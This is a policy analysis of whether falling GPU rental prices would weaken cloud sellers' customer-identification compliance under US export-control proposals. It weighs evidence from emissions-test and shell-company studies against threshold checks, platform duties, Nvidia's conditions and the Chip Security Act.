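Honest customers may leave too, if the checks delay their work or they dislike handing over documents. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models this problem among banks that choose how much to invest in detecting illicit activity. When customers bear part of the cost of detection, a bank that invests more loses customers to competitors, so banks invest too little. According to the paper, a mandate to share detection work can lead banks to comply "in form but not substance" unless it offsets this cost. These conclusions come from a mathematical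 model, but a GPU seller could easily behave the same way, for example by collecting customers' documents without reading them.

How many customers leave depends on what competing sellers require. If all sellers ask for the same documents, customers can't avoid providing them by switching. Gaps in coverage therefore make compliance more expensive for covered sellers. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) reported concern that American providers would be at a competitive disadvantage because US allies had not announced similar requirements. The draft partly accounts for this problem. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) notes that the Commerce Secretary would have to consider any "significant competitive disadvantage" before choosing special measures against foreign accounts.

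### What the government expected compliance to cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the administrative cost of its 2024 proposal by multiplying hours of work by hourly pay. It valued an operations manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157, including benefits and overhead. The table gives its estimates for one firm.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
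| Reading the rule | $1,806 | $1,806 | Once |
| Writing the identification program | $9,440 | $9,440 | Once |
| Checking new foreign accounts | $3,894 | $38,940 | Every year |
| Updating the program | $4,872 | $39,624 | Every year |
| Certifying it to the government | $1,729 | $3,617 | Every year |

The recurring tasks together cost about $10,500 to $82,000 a year. Sellers with foreign resellers would also spend about $15,700 once to teach those resellers the rules, and $4,000 to $11,000 a year to process reports.

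The bureau estimated that checking an account costs only about $39 because it assumed each check would take 20 minutes. That is plausible for an individual with a passport, but tracing a company's owners through several countries could take days. The estimate also leaves out software, outside verification services and lost customers. At $39 each, a seller would have to check about 51,000 new foreign accounts a year to reach the $2 million in the invented example. A smaller seller could reach that amount by turning away only two customers like the one that wanted 100 H100s.

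Some of these costs hardly depend on how much a firm sells. A company with 10,000 GPUs and a host with eight would both have to update and certify a program. Those two tasks cost $6,601 a year on the bureau's low estimate. Under the assumptions used earlier for a host on a platform, eight H100s listed at $1.49 an hour earn about $23,000 a year after running costs, and the tasks would take 29 percent of that. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the GPUs would earn about $10,200 and the tasks would take 65 percent.

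For the company with 10,000 GPUs, even the high estimate for those tasks would be about 0.15 percent of earnings at $1.49 an hour. A real host with one server would probably write a very short program and spend far less time on it than the bureau assumed. But the calculation shows why falling prices make fixed costs a bigger problem for small sellers.

The bureau judged that four large providers dominated the cloud market, but it knew that many of the affected firms could be small. About 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers in its upper estimate had fewer than 500 employees. Its options for reducing the burden, such as letting a reseller adopt its supplier's program, would reduce paperwork but wouldn't bring back customers who had left for a seller with no checks.

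### Leniency as a way to compete

The clearest evidence that competition can weaken compliance comes from vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Private garages run the tests, and a driver whose car fails may take future repair work elsewhere, so the garage has a reason to pass cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010.

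Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which other factors the estimate accounted for. About 7 percent of cars failed, so even at the low end, a garage with one more rival nearby passed roughly one in every 100 cars it would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

Several comparisons suggest that garages were deliberately passing cars that should have failed in order to keep customers. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

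The most useful comparison for identity checks is between older and newer cars. Mechanics could clear a car's stored fault codes, but this left some of its self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars built from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each extra rival raised the pass rate for older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones. The strict, specific test for newer cars removed most of the room for leniency, whereas the 2024 proposal leaves much more because sellers choose their own verification methods.

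New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. But they were stricter than established garages when they had no rivals nearby, and more lenient only when they had five or more. Many GPU sellers are also new, and a glut would force them to compete for customers who already have accounts elsewhere.

The comparison with GPU rental has two weaknesses. First, the state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't attract customers by charging less. GPU sellers can, and because an H100 still rents for about five times the lowest price worth accepting, they have a lot of room to cut prices before leniency becomes their only way to compete. Second, every driver with a failing car benefits from a false pass, whereas most people who rent GPUs have nothing to hide and gain only a little convenience when a seller skips the identity check.

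### How closely companies weigh risk and reward

The calculation assumes that companies notice changes in risk and reward. Researchers have tested this by posing as customers. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of an experiment on firms that set up shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. International standards require these firms to identify the shell companies' owners.

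In the first round, in 2010 and 2011, the researchers emailed almost 3,800 firms under the names of invented consultants from different countries. They asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. Of the firms that replied, 22 percent asked for no identification, and the figure was more than 40 percent among the American firms that replied.

*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reported that firms complied less often when the customer offered to pay a premium. This makes sense, since refusing a customer who offers more means giving up more money. A seller with idle GPUs might place a similarly high value on an ordinary payment.

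Banks behaved differently. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks barely distinguished between risky and innocuous companies asking to open corporate accounts, and barely responded to how much money a company offered. The researchers invented a dozen companies and sent over 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks, according to PoliSciData's *Global Experiment*. They think the banks may have been following routines. If large GPU sellers behave like these banks, a fall in profits wouldn't quickly lead them to abandon their checks, but the checks might not have been very good to begin with.

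An email from an unknown small company is a weak test of whether a large bank would relax its checks for profit, because the account would hardly affect its earnings. A neocloud that has just lost its main tenant might need one new customer to make its next loan payment. Neither experiment examined how firms behave when their survival is at stake or compared markets with more and less competition.

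The shell-company results also suggest that outside pressure on sellers improves compliance. In the first round, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore financial centers to find one that asked for no documents, but only about 10 in rich countries. Findley and colleagues think the offshore centers probably improved because international bodies and the United States had pressured them. The strictness of local laws was a weaker guide to behavior, accounting for only about 17 percent of the variation in compliance among the places compared.

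A decade later, firms broke the rules in 10 percent of approaches, up from 8.7 percent, even though many countries had tightened their laws. The researchers contacted a different set of firms the second time, so the small increase may not be real. But the results showed no sign of the improvement one would expect if stricter laws were enough.

### Lower profits and risk-taking

Research on banks comes closest to testing what happens when V falls. American banks began to fail in large numbers in the early 1980s, after decades of stability. Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) examined whether competition had reduced the value of banks' charters, leaving banks with less to lose and so more willing to take risks. It found a link between falling charter values and rising risk, and became a standard reference for the idea.

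Later research is much less consistent. Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship between competition and stability, even after correcting for moderate publication bias. Results also depended on how researchers defined competition and stability.

*Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025) found the opposite of what Keeley's argument predicts. Among American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, those with higher franchise value went on to hold less capital and face a higher risk of insolvency. De Nicolò's theoretical models include the incentive in Keeley's argument, but they show that other market forces can outweigh it.

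One such force is fear of failure. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which lower margins bring banks closer to failure, and the banks respond by making safer loans. But in that model, the lower margins still make banks less stable overall. A GPU seller under similar pressure might avoid a questionable customer because it could not survive an investigation.

Risky lending differs from skipping identity checks because a risky loan is usually legal and deposit insurance lets banks take risks without alarming their depositors. GPU sellers have no equivalent insurance. The banking research is therefore best read as a reason not to assume that a fall in V will change behavior as much as the simple calculation implies.

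### Reasons to check customers without a rule

Payment fraud gives sellers their own reason to check customers. If someone rents eight GPUs for 48 hours with a stolen card, the cardholder can have the payment reversed after the work is finished. At $3 per GPU-hour, the seller loses $1,152 in revenue. A marketplace may lose more than an ordinary cloud company because it may already have paid the host.

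This incentive also depends on whether GPUs are scarce. During a shortage, the thief takes hours that an honest customer would have paid for. If the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, the seller loses only the running costs, about $88, and perhaps a fee for the reversed payment. A marketplace still has to decide who pays the host, so its incentive to prevent fraud should weaken less than that of a company that owns its chips.

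Fraud checks are narrower than identification rules because sellers use them to confirm that a payment is genuine, which doesn't require knowing who owns the customer. Confirmed cryptocurrency payments generally can't be reversed, so a seller that accepts them has little financial reason to ask who sent the money.

Business customers also exert pressure, as Runpod's move toward certified data centers shows. But the audits they rely on mostly concern the protection of their own data. An auditor may confirm that a seller controls access to its servers and keeps proper logs without checking whether the seller knows who its other customers are. Having the documents and staff for such audits would at least make an identification program cheaper to add.

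Lenders may have more influence over heavily indebted sellers. CoreWeave can borrow more against contracts with investment-grade customers, so it has a reason to seek customers whose finances a lender can examine. Banks also reportedly paused loans for projects affected by the remote access rule. A neocloud that depends on new borrowing therefore has to satisfy its lenders as well as the government, though it has less reason to satisfy lenders once they refuse to lend any more.

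Nvidia's influence over neoclouds probably also weakens when chips are plentiful. While its newest chips are scarce, a neocloud that breaks Nvidia's limits on Chinese customers risks losing its place in the queue for them. In a glut, the same company might not want more chips, or could buy them secondhand.

### Penalties and the chance of detection

Large companies have paid large penalties for breaking export-control and anti-money-laundering rules. In April 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security $300 million for selling more than seven million drives to China's Huawei without licences. Seagate's main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei, so it gained sales by continuing. When most sellers in a market comply, one that doesn't can attract the customers the others refuse.

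The bureau said the penalty was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit from the sales. A fine of exactly twice the profit deters a company that weighs only the profit against the risk of the fine if the chance of detection is above one in two. If the chance is lower, the company must also fear harm to its future business to be deterred.

Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The university bought under another name, and prosecutors said Cadence employees knew of the connection. Collecting an identity document from the named buyer would not have solved the problem, because the company already had the information it needed to refuse the sales.

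A highly profitable bank can also neglect its compliance checks. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its American anti-money-laundering program. The US Justice Department said executives had refused to increase the program's budget from year to year even as the bank's profits and risks grew. Low expected future profits can't explain that decision.

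At $250,000 per violation under the 2024 proposal, the $50 million fine in the invented example would require 200 violations. Officials could quickly find that many at a large seller that had skipped checks on thousands of foreign accounts. A small host might have only a few violations and almost no money to pay the fines.

The chance of detection is more uncertain than the maximum fine. According to Gibson Dunn, the Commerce Department office responsible for the technology rules had done relatively little enforcement by early 2024. Under the draft, the department would use sellers' annual certifications to decide, based on risk, which sellers to investigate. If the rule covered all 1,837 firms in the bureau's upper estimate, investigating 2 percent of them would mean about 37 investigations a year. Each investigation would have to find any violation that existed for the chance of detection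 to match the 2 percent used in the calculation.

Sellers that never filed a certification would be harder to find, and officials might not even know they existed. A seller could also lose business before being fined. Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract while Megaspeed was still under investigation. Such losses make V matter even when a prosecution fails or takes years, but only for a seller prominent enough for its partners to hear about the investigation.

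### Evidence from GPU sellers

The steep fall in H100 rental prices up to the autumn of 2025 would have been a good test of whether price competition weakens compliance if sellers had been required to identify their customers, but that requirement was only a proposal. Sellers did have to obey sanctions law, but no public study appears to have tracked whether they checked customers less carefully as prices fell. Authorities have not attributed a GPU seller's missing checks to price competition in any known enforcement case.

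The evidence from the remote access rule covers only a few weeks. The Asian neoclouds that began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones had idle chips in the meantime, which suggests that some sellers gave up revenue to obey the rule. Sellers that ignored it are unlikely to tell a broker or a reporter, so the known cases may overstate compliance.

Researchers could adapt the shell-company experiment to GPU rental by asking sellers which documents they require from customers with different apparent risks, then repeating the questions as prices change. Comparing heavily indebted sellers with others would show whether financial pressure mattered. Researchers would still have to check the answers against what sellers did when a customer tried to open an account, because staff may not apply a strict written policy.

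### How the pressure differs among sellers

Hyperscalers have the least reason to weaken their checks during a glut. GPU rental is only part of their business, and a serious violation could damage their other cloud services and government contracts. If a violation put $10 billion of future profit at risk, even a 0.1 percent annual chance of losing it would justify spending $10 million a year on compliance. TD Bank's case shows that a large company with much to lose may still underfund its checks, but if a hyperscaler did so, falling GPU prices would probably not be the main cause.

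Price competition is most likely to weaken compliance at indebted neoclouds. They have many chips to rent out and fixed loan payments to make, and their future profits depend almost entirely on GPU rents. Their biggest customers sign negotiated contracts, so a neocloud would probably fail by accepting a convenient story about who owns a customer. This risk would be greatest after lenders had stopped lending but before the company closed or found a buyer.

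Small resellers may have too little reason to comply even when prices are high. Suppose compliance would cost a reseller $10,500 a year, the reseller has $100,000 that the government could take as a fine, and it expects $50,000 in future profits. It would comply only if the chance of detection were above 7 percent. If a glut cut its future profits to $10,000, the chance would have to exceed about 9.5 percent. Both figures are far above the 2 percent in the first example, so officials' ability to find these sellers matters more than changes in GPU prices.

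## Proposals to extend the rules to uncovered sellers

Officials have to find a small seller before they can make it check its customers. One proposal would largely avoid this problem by requiring checks only on customers who use enormous amounts of computing, which leaves small sellers out. Others would make a company that is easier to find, such as a rental platform or a chip maker, responsible for the checks.

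### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that American sellers investigate a customer only when its total use approached a threshold, initially about the computing needed to train GPT-4. Warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would give sellers time to start the checks, and a customer that reached the threshold without passing them would lose access.

These checks would go further than those in the 2024 proposal. A corporate customer would provide proof of incorporation, a tax number or similar identifier, and the names of its directors. Its owners would give their dates of birth, home addresses and government identification numbers. The seller would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. The seller would report customers who fit a high-risk profile, such as those whose funding was unclear.

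Heim and Egan narrowed the scheme in their comment to the US government that December. It would cover only chips already under export controls, with the threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110. Sellers would need a licence to provide more than that to companies on the Entity List, a US export blacklist. Heim and Egan commented as individuals, not on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim worked.

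No small host could reach this threshold. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about 1,000 years to perform 10^26 operations:

10^26 ÷ (8 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 3.2 × 10^10 seconds

A customer who rented every GPU that Sacra attributes to Vast.ai would need almost six months to complete a training run of this size, even if all of them were H100s. A few large clouds would therefore do the customer checks, and one of them, Microsoft, had already called for such checks. Heim and Egan estimated that the run would cost at least $350 million to rent, so a $100,000 investigation of the customer would add about 0.03 percent to the cost.

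The high threshold would miss most of the cases that worry officials. A hacker with one machine would never come near it. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips would take about 16 months to reach it at the same 40 percent utilization, and the firm renting them out was foreign anyway.

A lower threshold would catch more of these customers but also cover sellers that can hardly afford a compliance program. Egan and Heim suggested a compromise, with light checks on all customers and thorough checks on those above the threshold. The light checks would help investigators trace hackers but would bring back the problem of making thousands of individual hosts comply.

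### A duty on platforms and website operators

The government could reduce that problem by giving the duty to whichever company opens the customer's account. That would be the platform itself on Vast.ai or Runpod, and the operator of a website that signs customers up in a token-paid network. The Bureau of Industry and Security could do this in a final rule by defining "offers" to include running a marketplace for other people's machines.

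One platform could then check the customers of hundreds of hosts, including hosts abroad, and add up what each customer rented from all of them. The duty would not cover platforms with no US presence, customers who deal directly with a host on a token-paid network, or people who rent from a reseller that is the platform's customer. The rule would need a separate clause requiring such resellers to identify their own users.

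At the bureau's estimate of $39 per check, checking all 120,000 users that Vast.ai advertises would cost roughly $4.7 million, before software and lost customers. The platform could reduce this by checking only people who rent controlled chips, as Heim and Egan's narrower scheme would allow. This would exempt customers renting gaming cards, which makes sense for export controls but not for catching hackers.

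Platforms would probably resist being covered, since Runpod's terms already describe the company as only a venue. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, by contrast, has called for a broader definition of cloud services, though in a different law, the Remote Access Security Act.

### A shared register of customers

Neither a threshold nor a platform duty would catch a customer who spreads a large job across several sellers. Egan and Heim suggested that sellers share information to find such customers. In a later comment, they asked that sellers report customers approaching the threshold.

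Sellers could do this without exchanging their full customer lists by using private set intersection, in which two sellers compare encrypted lists and learn only which entries appear on both. The method finds a shared customer only if both sellers recorded the customer identically. The tax and identity numbers in Egan and Heim's scheme would help with this, unlike the names and addresses in the 2024 proposal.

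The register would also have to include customers well below the threshold. A customer using 40 percent of the limit at each of three sellers would exceed it by 20 percent without triggering any seller's 50 percent warning. Lowering the register's entry level would catch that customer but bring in many more innocent customers and small sellers. Foreign sellers would remain outside unless their governments joined.

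American antitrust law may restrict information sharing between competitors. Egan and Heim wanted official guidance or statutory protection for such sharing, and noted that the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission had accepted well-designed sharing of cyber threat information. Alternatively, sellers could report only to the government, which would need staff to do the matching. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which combines banks' reports, had a 2024 budget of $229 million.

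For customers below the threshold, Heim and Egan proposed a much simpler requirement, that American sellers tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing they had contracted to each region. These totals wouldn't identify any customers, but a sudden rise could show officials which regions to examine.

### Conditions passed from the chip maker to the renter

A chip maker can impose conditions on foreign companies that American identification rules don't cover. Nvidia, for example, has set a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a complaint that this "will definitely hurt business". Nvidia also asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips, according to a report by The Information described in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer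 Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

On November 30, Nvidia said it would also require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for locating chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) noted that the company gave no start date.

A neocloud's customer list shows Nvidia only who rents directly from that neocloud. If one of those customers is a reseller, Nvidia would also need the reseller's list, and so on down the chain. Each contract could require the next company to collect and pass on this information, but Nvidia would have little power over a reseller that never buys chips from it. Hosts with secondhand GPUs have no contract with Nvidia.

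The software is free, but compliance takes time. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a smaller Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, complained that honest customers who had already passed checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) also quotes him as willing to adopt the software if it helps those customers get chips.

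Nvidia is policing its own customers here, and it loses money when it refuses a good one. Its chief executive told senators on December 3 that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The government can make conditions on customers binding by writing them into export licences, as it did in January 2026 for certain chips going to China. A company that broke them would risk a penalty as well as the loss of its chip supply.

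### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some location or inventory checks compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Secretary one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether a chip had been illegally diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes this text.

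The Secretary could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections and electronic location checks. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted certifications from American-headquartered companies that still controlled their chips.

In an electronic location check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometers. Using several servers can narrow the area. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two warehouses in the same city.

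These checks could have helped investigators look for the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia's first audit didn't find. But they wouldn't identify renters, so a chip in Johor would pass even if a company in Beijing were using it remotely. Chips that stay in the United States wouldn't need a mechanism, so the host in Ohio would be unaffected.

A different clause of the bill could help more with uncovered sellers. According to Rehman, it would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. That would give officials a list of foreign owners, some of whom rent their chips out. The bill wouldn't require the department to keep this record, but Rehman argues that it should.

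Rehman also criticizes the inspections. The bill calls them periodic and doesn't require them to be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Stronger mechanisms could be four years away, since the department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted passages support this reading of the deadlines.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Two weeks later, it announced a plan to require location software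 from foreign neoclouds, which makes the claim that tracking is infeasible harder to defend.

As of December 4, 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and expected the defense package within days. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren also supports the bill. A companion measure in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers.

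### Privacy and stolen identity data

Identity checks would require many more companies to store information that thieves want. Under the 2024 proposal, a host with eight GPUs and no security staff might have to keep customers' addresses, payment details and login records for two years after they left. Customers can't change a stolen date of birth the way they can change a password. Some people, such as journalists analyzing leaked files, also have good reasons not to leave a record that the government could demand. Egan and Heim accept that intrusive rules would provoke a backlash, citing Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI.

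Some proposals would check only very large customers and rely on usage figures that sellers already hold. This works well for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars, which has already given its bank much of the same information. It doesn't help with light checks on every customer, but for those, sellers could accept reusable credentials like the ones suggested for token-paid networks. Fewer companies would then store the data, though each would be a more valuable target for attackers.

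The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that electronic location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. This claim is more plausible for a check that reports only a chip's location than for the optional record of end users.

### Costs that favor the largest clouds

Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small resellers, which may also lose customers who chose them because signing up was easy. If enough small sellers close, the larger companies that remain will face less competition and can charge more.

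Heim and Egan reply that a high threshold confines the costs to companies that can absorb them. Banking checks cost far more in total because they apply to far more customers. This reply is convincing for their own scheme. A duty on platforms would also avoid much of the problem because hosts would share one compliance program, although a new platform would still be at a disadvantage against an established one.

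### Customers who leave for foreign sellers

If only American sellers ask for documents, customers can rent elsewhere. Heim and Egan also warn that American companies might transfer ownership of their overseas data centers to foreign firms to escape the rules, which would leave the government knowing less than before. Tan adds that vetting costs could lead foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips instead, and that other countries would object to American rules governing facilities on their soil. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths.

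Several factors discourage customers from moving to less regulated countries. Data laws may require them to use data centers in a particular country, and distant data centers respond more slowly. Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export. In the longer term, Egan and Heim want an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them. Washington could also threaten to withhold chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. If customers moved anyway, Egan and Heim think that might justify tougher export controls.

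### What intelligence agencies might lose

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad, including Chinese AI developers. If new rules push a developer to a Chinese-owned data center, the government loses both this source of information and the option of cutting the developer off at a critical moment. Tan points out that the government can use that option only once.

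Supporters of controls reply that watching a rival train a powerful model doesn't make up for supplying the computing power. The agencies may also have little to lose if, as Tan suspects, most Chinese companies already avoid U.S. data centers.

The objection is much stronger against bans than against identification requirements. An agency learns more from an account if it knows whose account it is. Heim and Egan favored identification over a general ban partly to preserve access to intelligence. Still, a customer who wants to stay anonymous may leave when a seller asks for documents.

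### Waiting until the gap grows

One could accept these objections and not extend the rules to platforms and token-paid networks while they are small. On this view, rules would certainly impose costs now to prevent a problem that may never become large.

Waiting to extend the rules is reasonable for frontier training on current evidence. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed. Akash rented out an average of 84 GPUs in early 2026, or about 180,000 GPU-hours a quarter. That is nearly 400 times less, and many of those GPUs were weaker than an H100. The small size of platforms and networks without identification duties would no longer be a reason to wait if together they rented out the equivalent of 70 million H100-hours in one quarter, enough for such a run. Regulators should probably act sooner, since writing a rule takes years and specialized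 models need less computing.

For export controls, the relevant quantity is much smaller. The remote access rule's limit corresponds to about 1.6 million H100-hours a quarter. If one platform's records showed that customers with unverified headquarters were renting more than that in controlled chips, the platform could be supplying a restricted company above the limit. The total wouldn't prove this, but it would justify asking those customers who they are.

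The argument for waiting doesn't hold for hacking, because an attacker may need only one machine. It also doesn't hold for foreign companies that own their chips, because some, such as Megaspeed, are already large.

### How the proposals would perform in a glut

A glut would give officials more sellers to supervise and leave each seller with less money for compliance.

| Proposal | Effect of more sellers | Effect of lower earnings |
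|---|---|---|
| Checks above a high threshold | Few newcomers are large enough to matter | A seller with idle chips may not want to refuse a huge customer |
| Light checks by every seller | Officials have many more firms to find | Fixed costs take a larger share of income |
| Duty on platforms | New hosts don't need their own programs | Platforms fear losing customers to foreign rivals |
| Shared register | Any seller that stays out leaves a gap | Sellers have less money to join and keep records |
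| Conditions from the chip maker | Buyers of used chips may have no contract with it | Sellers that need no new chips have less to lose |
| Location checks | They can cover new owners too | Owners may struggle to pay for inspections |

Low prices would let more customers afford a run that reaches the 10^26 threshold. Heim and Egan estimated that such a run would cost $350 million, assuming $5 an hour for each H100. At $1.50 an hour, it would cost about $105 million. Large sellers would then have more customers to investigate, but the number of sellers for officials to inspect would remain small.

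Nvidia's own conditions would probably weaken most. Conditions in an export licence would last longer, because breaking them could still bring a penalty.

Location checks would be less useful at first if a glut came before the Chip Security Act took effect, because companies would already own most of the surplus chips. But the March text also covers transfers within foreign countries, so the requirement could apply to some older chips when their owners sold them. For chips that can't respond to an electronic check, the department could require inspections instead.

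Of the proposals that would identify small renters, requiring platforms to identify their customers would probably work best if a glut of GPUs brought in many new hosts. A platform that gained 1,000 hosts would still need only one identification program, whereas requiring light checks by every seller would add 1,000 more. This advantage would disappear if the new hosts listed their machines on foreign platforms that had no such duty.
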